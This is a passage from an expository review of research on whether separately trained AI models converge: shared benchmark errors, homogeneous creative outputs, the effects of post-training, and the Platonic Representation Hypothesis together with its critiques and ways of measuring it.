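Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is higher for easier questions, and *a*ᵢ is larger for questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Jo and colleagues estimated these numbers from the leaderboard answers. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result and checked whether the differences were correlated between models. Any remaining correlation is agreement that ability and difficulty don't explain.

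An analysis of two leaderboards, one with 72 models and the other with 451, found strong excess agreement when it gave every question the same difficulty, as the earlier studies had found. When it let difficulty vary, most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This objection also applies to Kim's measure, which uses only shared wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that when unconnected models get a four-option question wrong, they choose one tempting option 75% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 12.5% of the time. When two such models are both wrong, they will give the same answer 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM, where they expected 33%. Jo and colleagues accounted for this possibility by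 estimating a separate difficulty for every answer option.

Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty. They grouped questions by how many models got them right, found about the same similarity in every group, and concluded that difficulty was not distorting the trend. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so their check doesn't show whether similarity still rises with accuracy among equally hard questions. It also doesn't account for tempting wrong options.

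### Why a uniform group looks independent

Jo and colleagues themselves show that adjusting for difficulty has a serious drawback. The difficulty estimates come from the same models whose agreement is in question. Suppose all the models on a leaderboard were copies of one another. They would all get each question right or all get it wrong, so the method would rate every question as extremely easy or extremely hard. Difficulty would then explain all the agreement, and the copies would appear independent.

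Jo and colleagues saw something like this when they restricted the HELM data to OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data. The excess agreement between these models fell to the level of noise. As they added models from other companies, questions that had looked impossible turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the excess agreement returned.

The researchers confirmed the effect on 57 models they trained to predict income from census records. Of these, 40 were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. The random forests looked unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but related once they added other kinds of model. Estimating question difficulty from similar models may therefore hide a real connection between them, although ignoring difficulty may suggest a connection that doesn't exist.

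More data of the same kind would not remove the problem, because for any set of results, some null model can explain them. Suppose a null model assumes that, on each question, every AI model that answered correctly was certain to do so and every one that failed was certain to fail. This null model leaves no agreement unexplained. Jo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that the excess agreement falls towards zero as the null model allows for more separate kinds of ability, up to 64.

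The extreme null model is useless in practice, but milder versions raise the same problem. If ten models all fail the same 30 questions out of 100, those questions may be so hard that any separately built system would fail them. Or the ten models may have learned from text that lacks the necessary facts. Both explanations predict the same results, so the results alone can't show which is right. It is also unclear what counts as a hard question, since a question about a popular myth may be hard for every model that learned from the web and easy for a system that learned from textbooks.

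Choosing between the accounts requires information from outside the test, such as how developers built the models and how differently built systems perform on the same questions. Jo and colleagues advise analysts to decide in advance which causes of agreement to treat as ordinary, try several reasonable null models, and investigate when the results differ.

When the researchers followed this advice on the Hugging Face data, a null model with two kinds of ability split the models into two clusters. The clusters seemed to follow developer and model family, and did not correspond to strengths in different subjects. The researchers concluded that some of the excess agreement on Hugging Face is real, but they could not tell whether the same was true on HELM, which has fewer and more similar models.

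*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, provides further evidence that models share mistakes more than the questions alone would explain. Tieman and Markou gave 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, ten sets of test questions and collected five answers to each question. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws wrong answers towards the same option. Some excess agreement remained after they adjusted for this. The excess was about half as large among the pairs that wrote most differently in response to unrelated prompts as among the pairs that wrote most alike.

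Tieman and Markou measured differences in writing by compressing the models' texts together and separately, since texts with common patterns compress better together. Their result suggests that shared errors are related to how the models produce text, and not only to the difficulty of the questions. But their baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the excess shared errors may still come from hard questions. If all 38 models learned the same myth, it would count as a tempting option in the baseline, and that similarity would be missed.

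### Why more accurate models might agree more

Agreement between models rises with accuracy, which seems to support the shared-solution explanation, but a wrong answer is not a good solution, so the explanation needs an extra step to cover shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues still found the rise after controlling for developer, and Goel and colleagues found it among models from different developers. More accurate models may make the same mistake because it is the most plausible one. Suppose a question has one plausible wrong option and two silly ones. Two unconnected models that guess at random will pick the same option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, while two that can rule out the silly options will do so every time.

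Mistakes in the answer key can have a similar effect. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions in a four-option test. If two unconnected models each know the true answer 70% of the time, they will give the same answer on about 38% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. If each knows it 90% of the time, the figure is about 68%, because more of their apparent errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong. Part of the measured trend could therefore come from models agreeing more often on correct answers that are scored as shared errors.

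Developers of the most accurate models may use more of the same public text, similar instruction training, and output from the same leading models, which would produce the same trend. The steeper trend among instruction-trained models fits this explanation. Both studies controlled for company and architecture, but neither could hold training data constant, so they don't rule it out.

Whichever explanation is correct, rising agreement makes a second opinion from a rival company's best model less useful, but it doesn't show whether a strong model with a very different origin would also agree. Such a model should fail on different questions if the cause is shared data, but if the cause is the questions themselves, it should make the same mistakes as the others until it is good enough to solve them. The tests included no such model. Multiple-choice tests also allow only one right answer, so even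 proof that models share a solution there would be weak evidence about tasks with many good answers.

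## Comparisons of free-form writing

A request for a slogan or a short story has many good answers, so if separately built models give the same one, it is more likely that a common cause led them to it than that each independently found the best answer.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 short English requests from WildChat, a public record of real conversations with chatbots. They chose requests with no single right answer, such as one for a blurb introducing an invented religion. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model.

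They compared the answers using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. Fortier and colleagues later used them on the same 100 requests. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Jiang and colleagues reported that in 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models would give a user only a little more variety than asking the same model again. In the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor involving time, 1,250 answers from 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", one around time as a river and the other around time as a weaver.

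They also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models.

### Different ideas can look alike

Like agreement on test questions, these similarity scores need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, typically about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any sensible writers' answers would exceed that baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and usually a format, whatever ideas they express.

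Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured how similar answers to the same request are when they use different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original models. They separated the ideas in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer. The typical similarity between different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. About 32% of the pairs passed 0.8 by the first method and about 20% by the second, compared with about one in 2,000 pairs of answers to unrelated requests.

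Some excess similarity remains. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas. The stricter baseline may also hide some real similarity, because the different ideas it compares all come from models. If every model writes about a topic in the same style, that style raises the baseline. Jo and colleagues had the same problem with questions that looked hard only because similar models had failed them.

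An average similarity also can't show how the answers are distributed. Suppose two answers have a similarity of 0.85 if both use a river metaphor and 0.70 if they use different metaphors. If 80% of answers use the river and each of the rest uses a different metaphor, the average is 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.70 ≈ 0.80. A set in which all the answers are mild rewordings of one another can have the same average, even though it contains no alternatives.

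The count of eight models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models on average, because each model would have about a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of being missed. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has estimated how many models would appear if the 25 were as varied as different human writers.

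### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to, and did the same for the answers from the original study.

| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 of the original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |
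| The most common image after the river | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |

The shares in the first column add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors. There is therefore one dominant image and many rare ones, and the description of two clusters is wrong. A second reader, also a language model, labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first reader's labels, and almost always found an image that the first reader had recorded.

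The tail overstates how varied the answers are, because much of it comes from five of the 15 newer models, which often replied with several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The entropy of those answers was what 1.86 equally common metaphors would produce, so they were less varied than an even split between two metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they stress the tail because it affects the remedy. If models already produce other images occasionally, developers may be able to draw them out without retraining.

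Time was also a favourable example for the original study, because it produced more uniform answers within each model than any of the other eleven topics that Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen in advance.

Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper on October 6, 2026. They still report a "pronounced" effect and warn of long-term safety risks in the abstract, and they still describe a secondary cluster around the weaver in the text. They do acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify the answers and that embeddings may miss some creative variation. They also leave open whether the sameness comes from training data, post-training or something else.

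### Models compared with people

The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people may choose it nearly as often as models do, in which case the models are reproducing a human habit. If people choose it much less often, widespread use of the models could narrow what gets written. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most came from chatbots, so they did not use them as a baseline.

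Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. One asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett embedded each participant's full set of answers and measured the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) between participants.

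| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models did about as well as the people. They scored slightly higher for originality on the first and last tests, and slightly lower on the word-chain test. So a user who sees one list of uses for a fork has no reason to suspect that other users are getting much the same list.

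Some of the difference between models and people came from the form of their answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the distance was 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for the people, a gap about half the size of the original. They also compared five of Meta's Llama models with the seven models from different companies, and the average distances were almost identical, at 0.441 and 0.445. The comparison was too small to detect a modest difference, but there was no sign that using models from several companies produces much more variety.

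Comparing models with a human baseline assumes that the people answered unaided. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspicious participants and compared the rest with data from earlier in-person studies. People in the earlier studies varied somewhat more on the uses test and somewhat less on the other two, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on who took part. The comparison also counts careless or eccentric answers as variety and treats each model as if it were one person.

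That last assumption suits some questions better than others. If millions of people replace their own ideas with a model's, a crowd is the right comparison, because the crowd's variety would be lost. But a crowd is a demanding standard for judging whether models are unusually alike, because people differ in age, work and upbringing, while developers train every chatbot to act as a helpful assistant. A hundred copywriters trained at the same agency might also give similar answers.

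### Base models and post-training

Many researchers blame post-training for the sameness. Fortier and colleagues examined two families of models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, at each stage of post-training. Answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which the models train on example answers. Later training on preferences and rewards raised the similarity only a little, and the same requests continued to produce the most uniform answers.

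They then tested three base models. When they gave a base model only the start of a sentence comparing time to something, it produced images as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the answers became much less varied. The table shows each model's most common image and how often it appeared with that opening.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
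|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The three models come from different organisations, yet they share favourite images for doubt and for language, and their images for hope are closely related. But Llama's image for time differs from the others', and all three use different images for nostalgia. A model's writing can therefore be very uniform without matching that of other models.

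The experiment suggests that the preferences exist before post-training, but it doesn't show that they come from human writing. Recent web text includes much chatbot output, and a friendly opening like "Sure! Happy to help." may lead a base model to imitate that output. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting because its pretraining text contained more examples written in an assistant's style. They did not examine that text in detail, and in a preliminary analysis they found that word frequencies alone could not predict which image a model would favour.

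Other studies find a larger role for post-training but disagree about which stage matters most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of continuations a model treats as plausible at each step, of OLMo-2 models as they wrote stories. In the 7-billion-weight model, training on example answers cut the branching factor by 42.3%, and later training on preferences cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-weight model, preference training made the larger cut, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for training on example answers.

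*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also lists similar network designs and the shared practice of predicting the next word as likely causes. Nobody has yet separated these influences by training large models that differ in only one of them.

### Rewards for the consensus answer

Training on preferences can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that only a small majority of people prefer. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the language model. In the standard design, if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

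The language model then learns to earn high scores while staying close to its starting behaviour. A setting called β controls how strongly training holds it there. The ideal result of this training is

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(score/β)

Suppose the model initially writes A and B equally often. If β is 1, it ends up writing A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, and the model writes A about 98% of the time. Real training doesn't fully reach this theoretical optimum, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work that attributes a loss of variety to this kind of objective.

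Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models, which agreed less with the average human rating when people liked the answers about equally or disagreed about them. The study used 25 human ratings of each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. Training on the reward models' scores could push a model towards one of several answers that people like equally well. Jiang and colleagues did not train a model to test this, so it is an inference that uneven scores lead to uniform writing.

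Even if it is right, this mechanism explains uniformity within a model better than similarity between models. It would lead rival models to the same answer only if their raters or reward models had similar preferences. Shared tastes among raters could cause this, as could training on text written by the same few models. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models' output may add little variety because their answers are already alike. Repeated training on this output can then remove rare answers, as in model collapse.

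Some of the variety that training removes may be worth losing, since some of a base model's unusual metaphors are bad. Fortier and colleagues and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* both cite a study which found that models trained on preferences give more varied answers than base models when only good answers are counted.

### Restoring variety

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing each next word that its inventors designed to increase variety. It barely reduced the sameness, and they concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, and that one sampling method's failure doesn't mean other remedies would fail.

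They tested an easier way to increase variety, rewording the request, on 12 topics and 15 models. One rewording asked the model to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to consider what most models would write and do something different. All five rewordings produced more varied answers than the plain request on most measures. With the poet instruction, the pooled answers spread across about three times as many dimensions of the embedding space as with the plain request.

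The variety of ideas increased less than the variety of wording. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise by more than chance would explain, and the share of answers that the model could not classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether the new metaphors were any good.

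Rewording also varied each model's own answers more than it separated the models. With the poet instruction, a single model's answers varied along 66% more dimensions, but the models' average answers differed along only 26% more. On another measure, the average difference between models did not grow. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for product ideas. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas stayed close together and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

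Wenger and Kenett raised the distance between models on the uses test from 0.459 to 0.576 by demanding bold answers and promising a $200 reward. This closed about two fifths of the gap with people. Even demanding bland, unoriginal answers raised the distance to 0.492, so part of the similarity may come from the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant.

Changes to training can also help. *Beyond Surface Alignment* found that preference training done in repeated rounds avoided some of the narrowing caused by the usual version. Other researchers have proposed rewarding models for variety as well as quality. According to work cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, does not recover the variety that training has removed.

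If a one-line instruction can steer a model away from the river, the model's usual answer is a default and not a limit on what it can write. This kind of sameness is weak evidence that later systems must be alike, because a developer could reduce it in the next release. But a developer may have little reason to, since most people never change the default and each user sees only one answer at a time. In Raghavan's model of competition, users seek variety when duplicates are worth much less to them, but a person who wants a birthday poem loses nothing if a stranger receives a similar one.

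Similarity between models that remains after rewording is better evidence of something lasting, but its cause may still be temporary. As with the test questions, finding out whether the similarity depends on shared text and training would require a capable model of very different origin. For free-form writing, the raters' tastes would also have to differ.

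## The theory that separately trained networks learn the same representation

Neither the comparisons of mistakes nor those of writing include a capable model with a very different origin. Networks trained only on pictures are one candidate, because they share no training text with language models. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has proposed that both kinds of model will nonetheless come to represent the world in the same way. This is an ambitious version of the shared-solution explanation, because it predicts agreement across different data, designs and training methods.

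### From Anna Karenina to Plato

An earlier form of the idea appears in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021), which contrasted two extreme outcomes of training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that start from different weights or learn from different data develop incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks develop roughly the same representations. The second name comes from the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

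If the Anna Karenina scenario is right, part of one successful network should work in another with little loss of accuracy, and part of a better network should improve a weaker one. Bansal and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one image-recognition network to the later layers of another and training only a simple connecting layer. This raised error by at most 3 points when the networks had started from different weights, and by at most 5 when one had learned from labelled pictures and the other without labels. Early layers from networks that were wider, trained longer or trained on more data improved weaker networks.

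The two networks in a pair generally had the same design, though, and a working join doesn't prove that their representations match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (*Model Stitching*, 2023) found that joins between layers at very different depths could also work well, and suspected that the connecting layer was producing a different representation that happened to give similar results.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained "with different objectives on different data and modalities" (a modality is a kind of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall and mistake them for the world. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the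 same things, and networks trained on enough shadows recover the things that cast them. The hypothesis adds to the Anna Karenina scenario the claim that successful networks become alike because they are all modelling the same reality.

### Three pressures towards agreement

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks would converge. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Suppose a network sorts four animals (a bat, a sparrow, a whale and a trout) into groups, and can do a task only if animals with different answers never share a group. There are 15 possible groupings. If the only task is to say which animals fly, four groupings work. If the network must also say which are mammals, only one works, with each animal in its own group. Predicting the next word of ordinary text involves a great many tasks, from grammar to geography.

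But a smaller set of solutions can still include very different ones. In the animal example, a network that distinguishes all four animals can place the bat nearer to the sparrow or nearer to the whale. Shared tasks can force networks to agree on these distances only if the tasks depend on them.

Size is another pressure toward convergence, because if one representation is best, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Suppose two simple models are fitted to the curve *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1. One can produce only a straight line, and the other can produce only two flat pieces with a step between them. At *x* = 1, where the true value is 1, the best straight line gives 0.83 and the best step gives 0.68. If each model can use a hundred pieces, both come within about 0.01 of the true value and of each other. The argument assumes that a best representation exists and that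 the networks' training goals lead to the same one.

The remaining pressure is that networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly. The sequence 2, 4, 6 fits the rule 2*x*, which gives 8 next, but it also fits 2*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), which gives 14. Two learners that favour simple rules will both answer 8. Developers strengthen this tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

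However, what counts as simple depends on the learner, and nearly all leading language models are transformers. If networks learn similar representations because their designs favour the same kind of simple solution, the similarity has a shared cause, even if that solution is also a good one. Only the pressures from tasks and size clearly depend on there being few good solutions.

### Why similarity should match co-occurrence

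Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about where the convergence would end. The argument assumes an idealised world of separate events and a learner that sees one observation of each event, such as a word. In a task called contrastive learning, the learner has to tell genuine pairs of words, which come from nearby moments, from pairs drawn at random. It gives each word a vector and scores a pair by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that the pair is probably genuine.

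The ideal score depends only on how often the two words occur together. Suppose that in a collection of recipes "salt" and "pepper" each make up 1% of the words. A random pair will consist of "salt" followed by "pepper" 0.01% of the time. If the same combination makes up 0.4% of genuine pairs, it is 40 times as common among them. A learner that receives equal numbers of genuine and random pairs should therefore put the odds that this pair is genuine at 40 to 1. The logarithm of those odds, ln 40 ≈ 3.7, is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI):

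PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often *a* and *b* occur together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are how often each occurs overall. The PMI is zero if two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often. If the numbers of genuine and random pairs are unequal, every score shifts by the same constant.

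A learner must produce all these scores from a limited set of vectors. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is smooth enough, roughly meaning that each event tends to recur near itself and its links to other events do not vary too much. They concede that this condition is somewhat strict. When it holds, the learner's similarities converge to the PMI plus a constant, given enough data and training.

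Now suppose a second learner sees photographs of the same events. If every event produces exactly one photograph and one word, and no two events share either, then photographs of salt and pepper appear together exactly as often as the words do. The pair of photographs therefore has the same PMI as the pair of words, so the two learners reach the same similarities without seeing each other's data. Their vectors may still differ, because rotating all of a learner's vectors together doesn't change the similarities.

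### Where the argument needs lossless views

To extend its result from one kind of data to two, the theory assumes that photographs and text are lossless views of events. Without this assumption, each learner still reaches the PMI of its own data, but the two sets of PMI values need not agree. Suppose red and green apples are equally common, but red apples appear near strawberries six times as often as chance predicts and green apples twice as often. A learner trained on photographs will give red apples a similarity to strawberries of ln 6 ≈ 1.8 and green apples one of ln 2 ≈ 0.7. If the text uses only the word "apple", a learner trained on it will give both the same similarity, ln 4 ≈ 1.4. More data would make these figures more precise but would not remove the difference between the two learners.

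People also record the same thing at different rates in different media. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so the words "banana" and "yellow" may appear together less often in text than the fruit and the colour do in photographs.

To illustrate their argument, Huh and colleagues counted how often colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used the PMI to arrange the colours by similarity. They also arranged 20 colour words by how similarly language models encoded them. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. The example shows that the mechanism can work on real data, but colour is a topic on which photographs and text probably hold much the same information.

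The argument also covers only certain kinds of training. The proof does not extend to next-word prediction, although Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models trained that way also capture co-occurrence. Even contrastive learners may agree less than the hypothesis requires. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analysed two that learn from the same simplified world with different contrastive training goals. With enough data, the learners agree on which pairs are closer than others, but not on how much closer. If one learner puts two things at a squared distance of *D*, the other puts them at

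2(1 − *e*^(−*D*/2*t*))

where *t* is a training setting. If *t* is 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.8 and 1.7, so a fourfold difference shrinks to about a twofold one. Experiments within this simplified model supported the main predictions, but some results from ordinary trained networks contradicted the theory.

Identifiability theory, another mathematical approach to this problem, studies when the data and the training goal determine what a network must learn. *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self Supervised Learning Research* uses it to argue that Platonic convergence can occur in networks that learn without labels, but adds that the current theory cannot explain why those networks succeed in practice.

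### The limits that Huh and colleagues give

Huh and colleagues list several limits to their hypothesis, including that some information exists in only one medium. They doubt that language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest a weaker version, in which two networks' representations match only as far as the networks' inputs share information and their size allows. In a preliminary test, they found that language models' representations matched those of image models more closely when the captions were more detailed, as this version predicts. The measured match between text and image models in their main experiment was also far from complete, and later studies dispute what such measurements mean, as the next section explains.

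The hypothesis applies only to systems that must do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little, and a specialised system may do best with a shortcut that doesn't reflect the wider world. If competition favours cheap specialists over general systems, future agents will face only weak pressure from many tasks to converge.

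Another limit is that many developers aim for systems that reason as people do, which could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues also mention Hooker's hardware lottery, in which research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software. Both explain the trend by shared influences on how networks are developed, whereas the hypothesis attributes it to the reality that the networks represent.

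Finally, some fields have no common representation yet. Robotics, for example, has no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because robots are expensive and slow, which limits the quantity and variety of data. Other fields have since provided possible examples of convergence. For instance, Imperial College London presents the similarity of the seven materials models from the first section as support for the hypothesis.

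### What the shared representation would be about

In 2026 several philosophical papers accepted that networks are becoming alike in some way but rejected the link to Plato. *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics concerns only relations between data points. Huh and colleagues' argument ends with a statistic of how often things occur together, which would be the same whatever one believed about the reality behind it. The paper offers a different reading based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful groupings that people maintain through what they do. On that reading, the networks converge on a snapshot of human practice, and the shared pattern will change as people's practices do.

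Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

- different networks share a structure;
- the shared structure is growing;
- it represents the world accurately;
- its accuracy is increasing;
- it captures reality at the most fundamental level.

Ramidi and Scharp defend only the claim that networks share a structure. They take no position on whether it is growing or accurate, and they reject the claim that it reflects fundamental reality. Networks represent the English word "dragon" close to "serpent" and "monster", and its Portuguese equivalent close to "serpente" and "monstro". Pictures of dragons fit the same pattern, even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp also object to treating every text or image as an observation of the world, because many of the things people write and draw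 don't record anything. They attribute the shared structure to people, who experience the world in certain patterns and reproduce those patterns in the sentences they write and the photographs they take.

Huh and colleagues partly answer the dragon example. They allow an "event" to be anything that links observations to one another, with no further physical meaning, so a scene in a story could count. The shared statistic would then describe the stories people tell as well as the animals that exist. The mathematics still applies under this definition, but the conclusion is much closer to the one the critics already accept.

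Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the separate problem that similarity between networks doesn't determine what their representations are about. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, and so misrepresent the horse, or it might represent "dogs, or horses in bad light" and be accurate both times. A record of what triggers the state can't settle which of these it represents, and neither can a second network with the same pattern of states.

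One influential view in philosophy is that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Landau and Keren therefore recommend tracing how a network's later parts use a state and how that use leads to success or failure. They note that the hypothesis can also be read more modestly, as saying that networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. They object to the further inference from a shared model to a single underlying reality.

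Even researchers who find the evidence for convergence overwhelming disagree about its end point. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that networks share a list of which attributes belong to which objects. The list might record that an apple is a fruit, round and edible. Two networks could both learn this list but give the attributes different weights, because their designs and training differ. Both would then place an apple close to a pear, but they might place the two fruits at different distances from a lorry. This would fit the finding by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks match much more closely in their near neighbours than in their overall layout.

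### Knowledge of the world, not goals

The theory supports the shared-solution explanation, but the philosophical objections affect what it predicts. If networks are alike because they model the world itself, a system that learned only from radar or chemical sensors should develop similar representations where its data overlap with theirs. But it might represent the world quite differently if the networks are alike because people produced their data. The human record would then be a very broad shared cause of similarity. Changing suppliers would not remove it, but agents that learned mostly from their own instruments might avoid it. Comparing text models with image models can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because people wrote the captions and chose what to photograph.

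On either reading, the theory concerns what networks know, not their goals. The PMI of "arsenic" and "poison" is the same for a doctor and a murderer who have read the same books. We can also infer little about goals from the three pressures. Having to do many tasks well may narrow the range of useful representations of the world, but the developer chooses the tasks, and a system can use an accurate representation for almost any purpose.

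Shared concepts would still matter for safety. The forum post *an ontology of representations limits of universality* describes the hope that an AI system's internal concepts will match those of human science, so that researchers could read them without translating unfamiliar ones. That would make it easier to find out what a system was pursuing, even if its goals were unlike anyone else's.

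## Measurements of similarity inside networks

If separately trained networks come to represent the world in the same way, a network trained only on images and one trained only on text should represent the same things as similar. In 2024 Huh and colleagues reported some agreement of this kind, and more of it in better models. Researchers repeated and extended the measurements in 2026 and found that the result depends heavily on how agreement is measured.

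### How to compare two networks

The 2024 study relied mainly on a mutual nearest-neighbour score, computed on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten other pictures with the closest vectors, and a language model does the same with the captions. If four of the ten captions belong to pictures the vision model also picked, the score for that item is 0.4. The overall score is the average over all 1,024 items, so 0.16 means that 1.6 of the ten neighbours match on average. Two unrelated networks would match on about 0.1 of the ten, because each pick has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being in the other network's list.

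Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole layout instead of the closest items. For each network, the researcher makes a table of how similar every item is to every other and subtracts the averages. CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine between them. The score ranges from 0, for unrelated tables, to 1, for tables identical apart from their scale. Large differences dominate the result, so agreement that animals differ from lorries counts for more than agreement about how breeds of dog differ.

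Some researchers also use model stitching. Bansal and colleagues used it to test whether the later layers of one network can work with the early layers of another.

### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved, meaning that it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. Models that solved many tasks had similar neighbours, while weak models differed more from one another.

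Sixty of the 78 networks shared one design, the ResNet, which scans an image with small filters. They came in two sizes, and networks of the same size differed mainly in their training images, many of which were artificial. A network trained without real photographs is likely to do badly on tests that use them. The pattern may therefore arise partly because the strong models all learned from natural photographs. That would be a shared cause, but it would also be expected if contact with the real world produces convergence.

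The comparison between text and images is more informative because the networks had less in common. Huh and colleagues gave the Wikipedia captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the pictures to several kinds of vision model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Vision models trained on captions, such as CLIP, matched best. But the highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the networks.

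They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours partly because it may not matter exactly how far apart a network places unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it means their evidence covers only which items are close together, which is much narrower than their hypothesis about a whole model of reality.

### Scores that rise with a network's size

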